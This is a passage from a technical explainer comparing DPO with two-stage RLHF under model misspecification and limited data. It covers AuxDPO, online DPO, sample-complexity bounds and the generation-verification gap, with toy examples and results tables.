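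### Why a correct score protects the second stage

Two-stage fitting searches the same limited class of policies, but with a correct score it picks the one with the highest $V$. It is then guaranteed not to reduce expected quality below the reference policy's. The reference policy is in the class and has no penalty, so its $V$ equals its expected quality. The chosen policy's $V$ is at least that high, and its expected quality is its $V$ plus a nonnegative penalty.

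In the example with $\beta = 10$, two-stage fitting gives $t \approx -0.05$ and a quality of about 1.02. Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximation for small changes that makes this easy to check. With one parameter it is

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

where $s = (1, -1, 0)$ is the direction in which raising $t$ pushes the three log probabilities, and the covariance and variance are over responses from the reference policy. The covariance is $-1/3$ and the variance is $2/3$, so $t \approx -1/(2\beta)$. The pair distribution doesn't appear in this formula, because it doesn't affect what a correctly specified scoring model learns.

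The approximation is good only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$ it gives $t = -0.5$, while the exact optimum is about $-1.0$, where the short answer has a probability of 67% and the expected quality is 1.42.

Proposition 3 of Shi and colleagues covers the general case. If the scoring class contains $r^*$ and the policy class lacks $\pi^*$, two-stage fitting reaches the highest $V$ available in the policy class. DPO can at best equal it, and in some cases falls short. Their example of a shortfall uses the same kind of limited policy. The long and short answers both have a quality of 2, the medium one has a quality of 0, and judges compare every pair equally often.

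As with the weak scoring model, the evidence for long and for short answers cancels out, so DPO stays at $t = 0$ with a quality of 1.33 at any $\beta$. This policy can't favour both the long and the short answer over the medium one, but it can favour one of them. With the correct score and $\beta = 0.1$, the second stage moves to $t \approx 20$ (or equally well to $-20$), gives almost only long answers, and reaches a quality of 2.00. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty for moving that far outweighs the gain, so two-stage fitting also stays at $t = 0$ and the methods tie.

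The policy that always gives the long answer predicts the judge's preferences very poorly. Its implicit score gives the long answer a 98% chance of beating the short one, when the true figure is 50%. DPO therefore rejects the policy, even though its answers are as good as any.

### AuxDPO, a repair for DPO

Gopalan and colleagues use their approximation to modify DPO. Near the reference policy, the second stage responds only to the part of true quality that is correlated with a direction in which the policy can move. In the example, the qualities split into two parts:

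$$(1, 2, 0) = \left(-\tfrac12,\; \tfrac12,\; 0\right) + \left(\tfrac32,\; \tfrac32,\; 0\right).$$

The policy can express the first part. The second part, that the medium answer is worse than the average of the other two, has zero covariance with $s$, so it doesn't affect the best small change in $t$. Ordinary DPO can't represent this information, and when most comparisons involve the medium answer, it distorts $t$ to fit them.

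AuxDPO gives the information somewhere else to go. It adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit score of each response and fits these variables together with the policy. Left free, they could explain every judgement and the policy would learn nothing. So AuxDPO requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

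where the gradient lists how the log probability of the response changes as each parameter changes. The constraint confines $\delta$ to a null space, the set of adjustments that the second stage would ignore. In the example, $\delta$ must be equal for the long and short answers. It can absorb the $3/2$ in each, and $\beta t = -1/2$ remains, whatever the mix of comparisons. Proposition 9 of Gopalan and colleagues states that for large enough $\beta$ the result is the two-stage policy, up to a small error.

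In a simulation of the example with 50 comparisons between the long and medium answers and 5 for each other pair, DPO reached a quality of 0.895 and AuxDPO reached 1.199. With 10 comparisons per pair, DPO improved to 1.17 and AuxDPO stayed at 1.20. The reported figures correspond to $\beta = 1$. AuxDPO removes the dependence on the mix of comparisons, but at this $\beta$ its quality is still well below the 1.42 that exact two-stage fitting would reach with a correct score.

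The language-model experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPOP. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP penalises any drop in the probability of preferred responses. The tests were RewardBench v2, which has preferred and rejected responses to 1,870 prompts, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the preferred response, or the right option, the higher probability. The table shows the percentage change in this accuracy relative to the model before this training, which used either 80% of the same dataset or UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

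| Model | Test | DPO, same dataset | AuxDPO, same dataset | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | RewardBench v2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama3.2-1B | RewardBench v2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
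| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench v2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, but it didn't always beat the variants. With Llama3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training, IPO gained 14.6% and AuxDPO gained 12.5%. Gopalan and colleagues also scored the answers that Llama3.1-8B generated on MMLU-Pro. The untrained model got 25.4% right. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

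The experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF as a baseline, so they show only that AuxDPO beats other direct methods. The claim that it matches two-stage fitting rests on the theorem for large $\beta$.

The version of AuxDPO that ran on the larger models also differs from the one in the theorem. AuxDPO has two auxiliary variables per comparison, so even a few hundred thousand comparisons give far fewer variables than the 8 billion parameters of Llama3.1-8B. If the gradients of the training responses are linearly independent, which is likely with so many parameters, the only $\delta$ that satisfies the constraint on those responses is zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty on each small batch and add a term that keeps $\delta$ away from zero. Some of the gain may come from the extra variables acting as a regulariser rather than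 from the geometry that motivated them.

Another of their experiments does test the role of capacity, by training only the last layer or the last 25%, 50% or 75% of the layers, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report that AuxDPO often beat DPO at equal capacity, and clearly beat it in the most restricted settings, as one would expect if the policy's limits caused the problem. AuxDPO also uses more memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the GPUs used about 82 GiB each for AuxDPO and 29 GiB for DPO.

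### What fresh comparisons change

AuxDPO keeps the old comparisons and changes the model. Online DPO keeps the model and changes the comparisons: the current policy writes new pairs of responses during training, and a judge compares them. To see why this might help, compare the directions in which the two objectives push the policy. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two responses in a pair. Following a derivation by Shi and colleagues, the gradient of $V$ is

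$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta r^* - \Delta \hat r_\theta\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, \Delta \log \pi_\theta\Big],$$

while DPO moves along

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(y,y') \sim \mu}\Big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta \hat r_\theta)\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, \Delta \log \pi_\theta\Big].$$

The gradient of $V$ and DPO both correct the implicit score where it differs from true quality. However, the gradient of $V$ weights each pair by how often the current policy would produce it, while DPO weights it by how often it occurs in the data. DPO also measures errors in predicted probabilities instead of in scores. If the implicit score can match true quality, both kinds of error reach zero together, so neither difference affects the final policy. If the policy is too weak to match true quality, some errors must remain, and the weights determine which ones.

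Drawing fresh pairs from the current policy removes the difference in counting. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, this recovers most of the loss. The table shows the outcomes at $\beta = 1$.

| Method | $t$ | Probability of the short answer | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs long and medium | 1.00 | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
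| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 |
| Online DPO | −0.87 | 63% | 1.36 |
| Two-stage fitting, correct score | −1.00 | 67% | 1.42 |

Online DPO still measures errors in probabilities. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a large error in the scores can produce only a small error in probability. If one answer is truly 12 points better and the implicit score has it 4 points better, the predicted win rate is 98% instead of almost 100%, and DPO makes little further correction. A sampling method called PILAF compensates by drawing such lopsided pairs more often. Shi and colleagues prove that, with PILAF, the online DPO gradient approximates the gradient of $V$. Their bound on the error grows roughly exponentially with the range of true quality. It also grows with the mismatch between implicit and true scores, so the approximation is least reliable when the policy fits badly.

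Their Proposition 4 confirms that online DPO doesn't always close the gap. They return to the case of two equally good answers, now with a quality of 12 each, $\beta = 1$, and $t$ restricted to between −2 and 2. DPO and online DPO with PILAF both stay at the reference policy, with an expected quality of 8.0. Two-stage fitting with the correct score moves to one end of the range and reaches 10.6. Fresh pairs don't help because the policy still can't represent that the long and short answers are equally good and both better than the medium one.

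Proposition 7 of Shi and colleagues shows that online DPO can also beat two-stage fitting when the two classes match but lack true quality, a case where ordinary DPO and two-stage fitting tie. Suppose the long answer has a quality of 24, the short one 12 and the medium one 0, with the same limits on $t$. When judges compare all pairs equally often, the comparisons between short and medium answers keep $t$ at about 0.76, and expected quality is 15.8. With online DPO, the policy writes fewer short answers as $t$ rises, so those comparisons become rare. As a result, $t$ reaches 2 and expected quality reaches 21.0.

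Only online DPO received new judgements, so this isn't quite a comparison of direct and two-stage fitting. If developers refitted the scoring model on the same fresh pairs, the two methods would again produce the same policy when their classes match.

New judgements cost money, so developers may prefer to reweight the old ones. Off-policy correction weights each recorded comparison by the probability that the current policy produces that pair, divided by the pair's frequency in the data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama apply this method to scoring models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the weak-scorer example, ideal reweighting, repeated as the policy changes, would lead to the same fixed point as online DPO in the table above. Quality would rise to 1.36, even if 98% of the comparisons in the dataset were between long and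 medium answers.

Reweighting makes the estimates noisier. Suppose such a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, with 100 for each of the two rare pairs. Giving all three pairs equal weight means counting each rare comparison about 33 times, which reduces the effective sample size to about 450 by the usual formula. No weighting can recover a pair that nobody has judged.

### When both models are too weak

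Shi and colleagues next drop the assumption that the two classes match. In Proposition 8, the policy can express every score that the scoring model can, and more, and DPO can then outperform two-stage fitting. For example, suppose the linear scoring model that learns nothing from two equally good answers and a bad one between them is paired with a policy class that contains every policy except the ideal one. Two-stage fitting stays at the reference policy, while DPO gets arbitrarily close to the ideal. Removing a single policy is a technicality, but it shows that a policy class can be misspecified and still lose almost nothing.

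Two-stage fitting can also beat DPO under the same condition. Let the good answers have a quality of 1, set $\beta = 0.1$, and give the policy its usual single parameter $t$. DPO stays at the reference policy, with a value $V$ of 0.667. The scoring class is even more limited, with a single function that gives the long answer 0.1, the medium one 0 and the short one −0.1. Data cannot change these scores. The second stage turns them into a policy that gives the long answer 67% of the time, the medium one 24% and the short one 9%. The bad answer, which is the medium one, becomes less common, and $V$ rises to 0.729.

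In Proposition 9 the scoring model is the more expressive of the two, and again either method can win. To show that DPO can win, Shi and colleagues rely on an odd policy class that forces $t$ to be at least 10. The scoring model overestimates the quality of the good answers, so two-stage fitting pushes $t$ to about 20, while DPO stops at 10. But the long answer already has more than 99.99% of the probability at $t = 10$, so the two policies differ in value by only about five millionths. The example is enough for the proof, but it gives no reason to expect a noticeable loss from a more expressive scoring model.

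Shi and colleagues summarise all these cases by saying that each method returns the best policy in the class for the score it learns, which is the fitted score in two-stage fitting and the implicit score in DPO. The methods therefore differ only in that score, and whichever learns the better one gives the better policy.

This is a useful way to see the problem, but "better" can't mean better at predicting the judge's choices. DPO could have fitted the prejudiced score, which is in its class, but it fitted a flat score because that predicts the judge better, and the resulting policy was worse. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues derive a more suitable measure for scores that the policy can express. It is the squared error in score differences, averaged over pairs of responses from the policy that the score leads to. The prejudiced score has an error of 0.32 and the flat one 0.44, which agrees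 with the outcome. Developers can't calculate this error from a fixed dataset, because it depends on the true quality of responses that the trained policy will generate later. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is easy to measure, but it can rank the worse score higher.

### A test of all four conditions

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The harmlessness scorer that stood in for true quality was also built on GPT-2-large. They then trained policies on 10,000 prompts, held out 2,000 for evaluation, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

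The strong scoring model was the true scorer itself, and all layers of the strong policy were trainable. The weak versions were the partly frozen models described earlier.

| Scoring model | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | RLHF gains a clear advantage as the scale of true quality rises |
| Strong | Weak | RLHF does better |
| Weak | Strong | Online DPO does better |
| Weak | Weak | Online DPO does better |

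The theory predicts that the two methods tie when both models are strong. Shi and colleagues multiplied the true scores by 0.4, 1 and 4, and online DPO's result differed more from RLHF's as the factor grew. They attribute this to the error term in their approximation, which grows with the range of true quality. When both models were weak, RLHF did poorly, which they attribute to a scoring model that was weaker than the policy.

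The directions of the results match the theory, but the set-up limits how much they prove. The direct method was online DPO in all four conditions, so the experiment doesn't test DPO on a fixed dataset. Online DPO also received exact choice probabilities from the true scorer instead of individual judgements. For RLHF, Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a more stable method that uses least squares to fit the policy's implicit score differences to the scoring model's, on pairs that the current policy generates.

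This makes the test of the weak policy unusually well controlled. Both methods used pairs from the current policy and had access to the truth. They differed only in whether they measured errors in scores or in probabilities, and RLHF did better. This result supports Proposition 4 more directly than it supports any claim about ordinary DPO.

The results with a weak scoring model are harder to interpret because RLHF had worse information as well as a smaller model class, and either could explain why it did worse than online DPO. Online DPO was trained on fresh responses labeled by the true scorer. The weak scoring model was trained on a fixed dataset and, it appears from the description, on that dataset's own safety labels, which may not agree with the harmlessness scorer.

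Freezing layers is also an indirect way to create misspecification. It shrinks the model class, but nobody checked whether the class contained the ideal policy before freezing or excluded it afterwards. A partly frozen model may instead learn more slowly.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power kept their experiments small, and they didn't tune the training settings extensively. Each run took two to three hours on four GPUs. For larger-scale evidence, they cite other groups' results. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF outperformed DPO with Llama models when the reward signal was perfect, and Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF could beat DPO with Tülu 2 models when the scoring model was good. Both findings fit the prediction for a weak policy. But RLHF also trains on text generated by the current policy, which could give it an advantage even if the policy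 class were large enough.

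## Which method learns more from a limited number of comparisons?

Two-stage fitting usually learns more from a limited number of comparisons. In most experiments, a separate scoring model predicts new judgements better than the implicit score of a policy trained on the same data. Optimising a policy against that scoring model also tends to give better answers than DPO. Researchers disagree about why, and the theorem that proves such a gap covers a very narrow case.

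The propositions in the last two sections assumed unlimited comparisons. With a few thousand, the fitted score differs from true quality even if the model class contains it. Shi and colleagues call this implicit misspecification. Optimising a wrong score in the second stage does the same harm whether the scoring model couldn't represent the right score or had too little data to find it. But more comparisons reduce the error that comes from too little data, so the methods should be compared by how quickly their scores approach true quality.

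### What a policy has to learn from the same judgements

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can follow the ideal policy only by giving every next token the right probability. Shi and colleagues start from a formula in a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper. If $y_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ tokens of a response, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\; e^{q^*(x,\,y_{1:t})/\beta}.$$

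The quantity $q^*$ is the value of having written the response up to that token. If the response ends there, $q^*$ is simply the true quality $r^*$. Otherwise it is

$$q^*(x, y_{1:t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{q^*(x,\,y_{1:t},\,s)/\beta}\Big],$$

which averages over the tokens $s$ that the reference policy might write next and gives extra weight to the good ones.

In the earlier question about the South African president, with $\beta = 1$, an answer that names Ramaphosa has a quality of 2 and one that names Zuma has 0, however the answer is worded. Opening with "Cyril" commits the answer to the right name, so $q^*$ is 2. Opening with "The", as in "The president is", leaves the name undecided. If the reference policy goes on to name Ramaphosa 40% of the time, "The" has a $q^*$ of 1.27. If the reference policy had learned from older news and named him only 10%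 of the time, the same word would have a $q^*$ of 0.49, although true quality hasn't changed.

A scoring model reads the finished answer and has to learn only that one name should score 2 higher than the other. A DPO policy has to learn a value for "The", for "Currently" and for every other way to begin, and each value depends on what the reference policy would write afterwards. Over a complete response, the ideal policy's log ratios still add up to true quality, apart from the usual constant. Unlimited data would therefore lead both models to the same ranking, but the policy has more to learn before it reaches that ranking.

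This argument alone doesn't prove that DPO needs more data. Shi and colleagues point out that if the reward model and the policy both score a whole response as one weighted sum of features, they have the same best weights and need the same number of comparisons. A difference can appear only when the policy must assign probability token by token, as real language models do.

### The 2024 error rates

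The sampling errors in the bounds of Nika and colleagues show how fast the decision loss shrinks when both model classes contain the right function. With $d_R$ features for the score, $d_P$ for the policy and $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants, they are

$$\text{two-stage fitting: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons $n$ halves the two-stage loss and quarters the DPO loss, so DPO has the smaller loss once $n$ is large. If both methods use $d$ features, the two expressions are equal at $n = d/\beta^2$, and two-stage fitting has the smaller loss below that point. For 1,000 features, that is 1,000 comparisons at $\beta = 1$ and 100,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Nika and colleagues add that large language models usually have fewer comparisons than features, which would favour two-stage fitting. But their DPO theorem also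 requires $n$ to be large enough, so it may not apply when comparisons are that few.

Much of the apparent difference comes from $\beta$. If developers lower $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ as the data grow, the DPO loss becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the two methods differ only in how many features they need. Nika and colleagues expect the score to need fewer features than the policy in tasks with many steps, where an action affects what happens later. The token-level argument is a reason to expect the same for language models.

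### A task with a provable gap

Shi and colleagues went further and built a task in which the two models have the same number of features and the scoring model still needs fewer comparisons. A response consists of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and its true quality is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\, w^\top \psi(a) + \beta\, e_1^\top \psi(a,b),$$

where $\psi$ turns tokens into lists of $d$ features. Only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $w$ differ from zero, so only a few features of the first token matter. The second part is a bonus that depends on a single feature of the pair.

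The scoring model can learn $w$, which is mostly zeros. The policy chooses the first token before the second exists, so its weights for the first token must also include the bonus the reference policy is expected to earn afterwards. That bonus can depend on all $d$ features. In that case the policy's weights are no longer mostly zero, and it loses the sparsity that made the problem easy.

In Theorem 10, the error is the squared mistake in each score difference, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. It is of order $k \log d / n$ for the scoring model and $d/n$ for DPO. If $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 50$ and $n = 100{,}000$, these are about 0.0035 and 0.01, so the scoring model's error is roughly a third of DPO's. Both figures ignore constants, so the real ratio could be quite different.

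The scoring model also has large advantages in this comparison. Its weights for the second token are already known, and its estimator searches only for solutions with at most $k$ nonzero weights. An exhaustive search would try every set of 50 features out of 1,000, about $10^{85}$ sets. The theorem includes an estimator that a computer can run, but its error bound is $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$, or about 0.059 in this example, which is worse than the figure for DPO. The proof that no estimator can beat $d/n$ for the policy needs $n$ to be of order $d^2$, a million comparisons here. At such sizes, the practical estimator's bound is always looser than $d/n$. The theorem therefore proves a gap only for the impractical estimator, though the practical one may do better than its bound.

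The guarantee is even narrower for the policies themselves. Theorem 11 bounds the two-stage loss in $V$ from above by $\sqrt{k d \log d / n}$ and the DPO loss from below by $d^2/n$, for a vocabulary and reference policy chosen to make DPO do badly. With the same $d$ and $k$, these bounds are 0.59 and 1 respectively at a million comparisons. The DPO bound falls faster as $n$ grows and drops below the two-stage bound by about three million comparisons, after which the theorem no longer shows that the two-stage method has the smaller loss.

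Sparse preferences are plausible. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that a good scoring model on top of frozen features could work with only 4.2% to 7.5% of them. But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that Shi and colleagues' result needs unusual scoring models and an estimation method tailored to one true score. The proof also covers only two tokens. It is best read as an example of how the token-level problem can increase the data needed, not as an estimate of how much data DPO wastes on real text.

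Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment without any special estimator. They used judgements from PKU-SafeRLHF of which response was better and, separately, which was safer. They cut each training set to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons and held out 2,000 for evaluation. They trained one copy of their tuned GPT-2-large model with DPO and another as a scoring model that outputs a single number. Both fitted at least 85% of the training pairs. As the training sets shrank, the scoring model did better than the DPO model's implicit score on both kinds of judgement.

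The experiment compares the two scores directly, without a second training stage that could affect the result. It supports the claim that DPO needs more data, but it doesn't show that lost sparsity is the reason, because nobody measured whether the judgements were sparse. Like their other experiments, it is limited by a small model and little tuning.

### Six explanations for the gap in practice

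Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same policy when their model classes match. They then ran an experiment in which the classes nearly matched, and two-stage fitting still did better.

The task was again summarisation, and the models had to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The researchers tuned Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 117,000 example summaries. The scoring model and the DPO policy started from the same tuned model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. GPT-4o judged the final summaries on 600 posts, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

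They used DPO for the second stage as well, so that the choice of optimiser would not affect the result. For each post, the policy wrote 25 summaries, the scoring model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. This is usually called online DPO, but this report counts it as two-stage fitting because the labels came from a scoring model fitted to the old judgements. Both methods used the same settings and number of training steps. They also spent a long time tuning ordinary DPO, which did much better than in earlier papers.

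Two-stage fitting produced better summaries than DPO. Without any new human judgements, a round of it also improved a policy that DPO had already trained, and did so more than a second pass of DPO over the data. The advantage remained when the comparison used a direct calculation of the training objective instead of GPT-4o's verdict.

They considered six explanations. The simplest is that text written by the current policy is inherently more useful for training. They reply that, as noted earlier, machine-labelled text adds no information about what people prefer. But the choice of pairs can still matter if the policy cannot fit them all.

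Song and colleagues had proposed another explanation, that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues reply that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap but does not close it, and that SimPO, a related method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Their own comparison used the same form of penalty for both methods.

Adding machine-labelled examples for the prompts in the summary-tuning dataset nearly tripled the training set but barely improved the results. This suggests that two-stage fitting does more than make the optimisation problem easier. Redundant examples can make optimisation easier, just as a Sudoku is easier with more squares filled in than it strictly needs, but if that were the only benefit, the added examples should have helped more.

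The fourth idea is that scoring models make better use of varied data. The researchers tested this on a narrow dataset in which the tuned starting policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners. A round of two-stage fitting still improved the DPO policy, so varied data isn't necessary for the advantage. But two-stage fitting from the starting policy only matched DPO. The researchers found this unsurprising, since the scoring model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had labelled. Part of the original gap may still have come from the training pairs, because DPO caught up once it trained on summaries from the starting policy.

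A fifth explanation is that scoring models generalize better to unfamiliar text. To test this, they compared three kinds of score: a separate scoring model, DPO's implicit score, and an intermediate kind that adds up log probabilities without a reference policy. On held-out comparisons from the same source, the scoring model did best, followed by the intermediate kind and then the implicit score. The order was the same when each score was used to pick the best of many new summaries. The scoring model was therefore already ahead on familiar text, which this explanation does not account for.

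### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour the sixth explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one. Computer scientists call this a generation-verification gap. A completed Sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to produce. If good judgement follows a simple rule, a scoring model can learn it from few comparisons. The second stage then searches only the policies that are best for some simple score, while DPO must search all policies.

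Their Theorem 3.1 shows that if the second stage loses nothing, two-stage fitting gives the same policy as a direct fit restricted to policies that are best for some simple score. The only known convenient way to impose that restriction on DPO is to fit a simple score first.

However, both models start from the same network and can express equally many functions, so the scoring model doesn't have the advantage of fewer functions to choose from. Swamy and colleagues argue that neural network training favours simple functions even in large networks. They rely on other research for this and didn't measure how simple their scoring models were. Their indirect evidence is the earlier result that scoring models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as ones of the same size as the policy.

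If the hypothesis is right, two-stage fitting should lose its advantage when judging and writing are equally hard. This was tested in two ways, both of which added a round of two-stage fitting to a policy already trained with DPO.

One test simplified the writing task by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. With this simpler task, the extra round raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

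In the other experiment, they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To compute ROUGE-L exactly, a scoring model would have to predict the human summary of each post, and a model that could do that could also output the summary itself. The extra round brought no improvement, but another pass of DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

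These two results are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it predicted them and the other explanations didn't obviously do so. Each test changed more than the intended factor, though. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind. In the ROUGE-L test, the scoring model isn't given the human summary of a post, so it may have scored poorly, which would also prevent improvement.

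Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons, and two-stage fitting's lead over DPO stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 percentage points. Their hypothesis implies that the lead should disappear with unlimited data, but it showed no sign of shrinking within the available dataset. They suggest that the scoring model may learn more complicated rules as the data grows, while always staying simpler than the matching policy. That is possible, but with this addition the hypothesis fits either a shrinking or a constant lead, so observing a constant one gives it little support.

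### Why implicit scores generalise worse

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found that implicit scores perform worse, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of score on three preference datasets, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new comparisons from the same dataset, the methods were about even, with the separate scoring model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five such changes of data, the implicit score lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on average and 7 at most.

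The difference also appeared in the policies. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model by DPO, which raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. After two more rounds with fresh responses, the win rate reached 13.9% when the labels came from a separate scoring model and 11.1% when they came from the implicit score.

Razin and colleagues questioned whether the generation-verification gap could explain this. A response can have a high implicit score and still be very improbable, so a policy can learn to recognise correct responses without becoming likely to write them. They proved that an implicit score can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that chance starts at one in a billion and $\delta = \beta$, it need not rise above about one in 370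 million.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. They used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. Its implicit score ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate scoring model, but the DPO model never wrote a correct route.

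This refutes the idea that an implicit score must be inaccurate whenever writing is hard. It is weaker evidence against the token-level argument, because $q^*$ is unusually simple in this task. Suppose a correct route has a quality of 2, an incorrect one has 0, and $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a route correctly, $q^*$ is about 0.000006. If the chance is 40%, $q^*$ is 1.27. In this task, $q^*$ stays near zero until the route is almost finished, so the ideal policy needs almost no lookahead. The harder case is a reference policy that sometimes succeeds, with chances that vary from one opening to the next.

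Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why two-stage fitting gives better policies. For the accuracy of the scores, they propose a different cause, which is that implicit scores depend too much on particular words. Their argument follows what one training step does to the score of a new response. Let $h$ be the hidden representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from a prompt and response before its last layer. If training changes only the last layer, the score of a separate scoring model changes by

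$$\eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{w} - h_{l} \big\rangle,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ belong to the preferred and less preferred responses, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its representation is closer in direction to the preferred one. Since these representations tend to reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a preferred response should gain too.

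For an implicit score, training changes the score of a new response by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair's weight is positive if the tokens are the same but can be negative if they differ. Training on "Yes, I agree" can therefore lower the score of "Absolutely, that's my view".

The effect is clearest for responses of one token. The difference between two responses' implicit scores then depends only on the last-layer weights for their two tokens, and training on other tokens does not change these weights. Two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep equal scores, so the model can rank them no better than chance. A separate scoring model can rank them correctly if their representations are well organised.

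The experiments, which trained all the parameters, showed the same weakness. In the simplest one, models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of score ranked the original wordings perfectly, but on paraphrases the separate scoring models were always right and the implicit scores were right about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had mostly pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

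Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat comparisons or on mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy on new comparisons. "Reworded" covers changes that mainly affect the wording, such as paraphrases and translations, and "new subject" covers a change of topic, such as from chat to mathematics and code.

| Training data | Test | Separate scoring model | Implicit score |
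|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Rewording hurts the implicit score most after training on mathematics, when its accuracy falls almost to chance. The explanation also fits the scoring model's lead on familiar chat data, where new responses often express similar ideas in different words. Further tests ruled out the reference policy and the use of representations from the middle of a response as other causes. A third kind of scorer, which gives the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good, behaved much like the separate scoring model.

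The results for two-word summaries are hard to reconcile with this account. Dependence on particular words should matter at least as much in very short responses, yet two-stage fitting gained almost nothing on these summaries. This doesn't rule the account out, because Swamy and colleagues measured the quality of the summaries in that test, not the accuracy of the scores. Both causes may also operate at once.

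Neither account explains why the implicit score was almost 10 percentage points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues had found that the separate scoring model did better on nearly all unfamiliar data, but their datasets covered chat, instructions and summaries, and they left code and reasoning for later work. Razin and colleagues leave open whether implicit scores are consistently better on some kinds of data.

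## Does fitting the decision rule directly mean making fewer bad decisions?

Fitting the decision rule directly doesn't necessarily mean making fewer bad decisions. DPO is direct in that it skips the separate scoring model, but it still picks the policy whose implicit score makes the recorded judgements most probable. Other methods are direct in a different sense, because they choose a model's parameters by the quality of the resulting decisions, even if the model then predicts the data less well. Operations researchers, who study problems such as how much stock to order, have proved that these methods can make better decisions when the model is wrong. Those theorems don't apply to DPO, because a pairwise judgement doesn't show how bad a decision was.

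### Three ways to stock a shop

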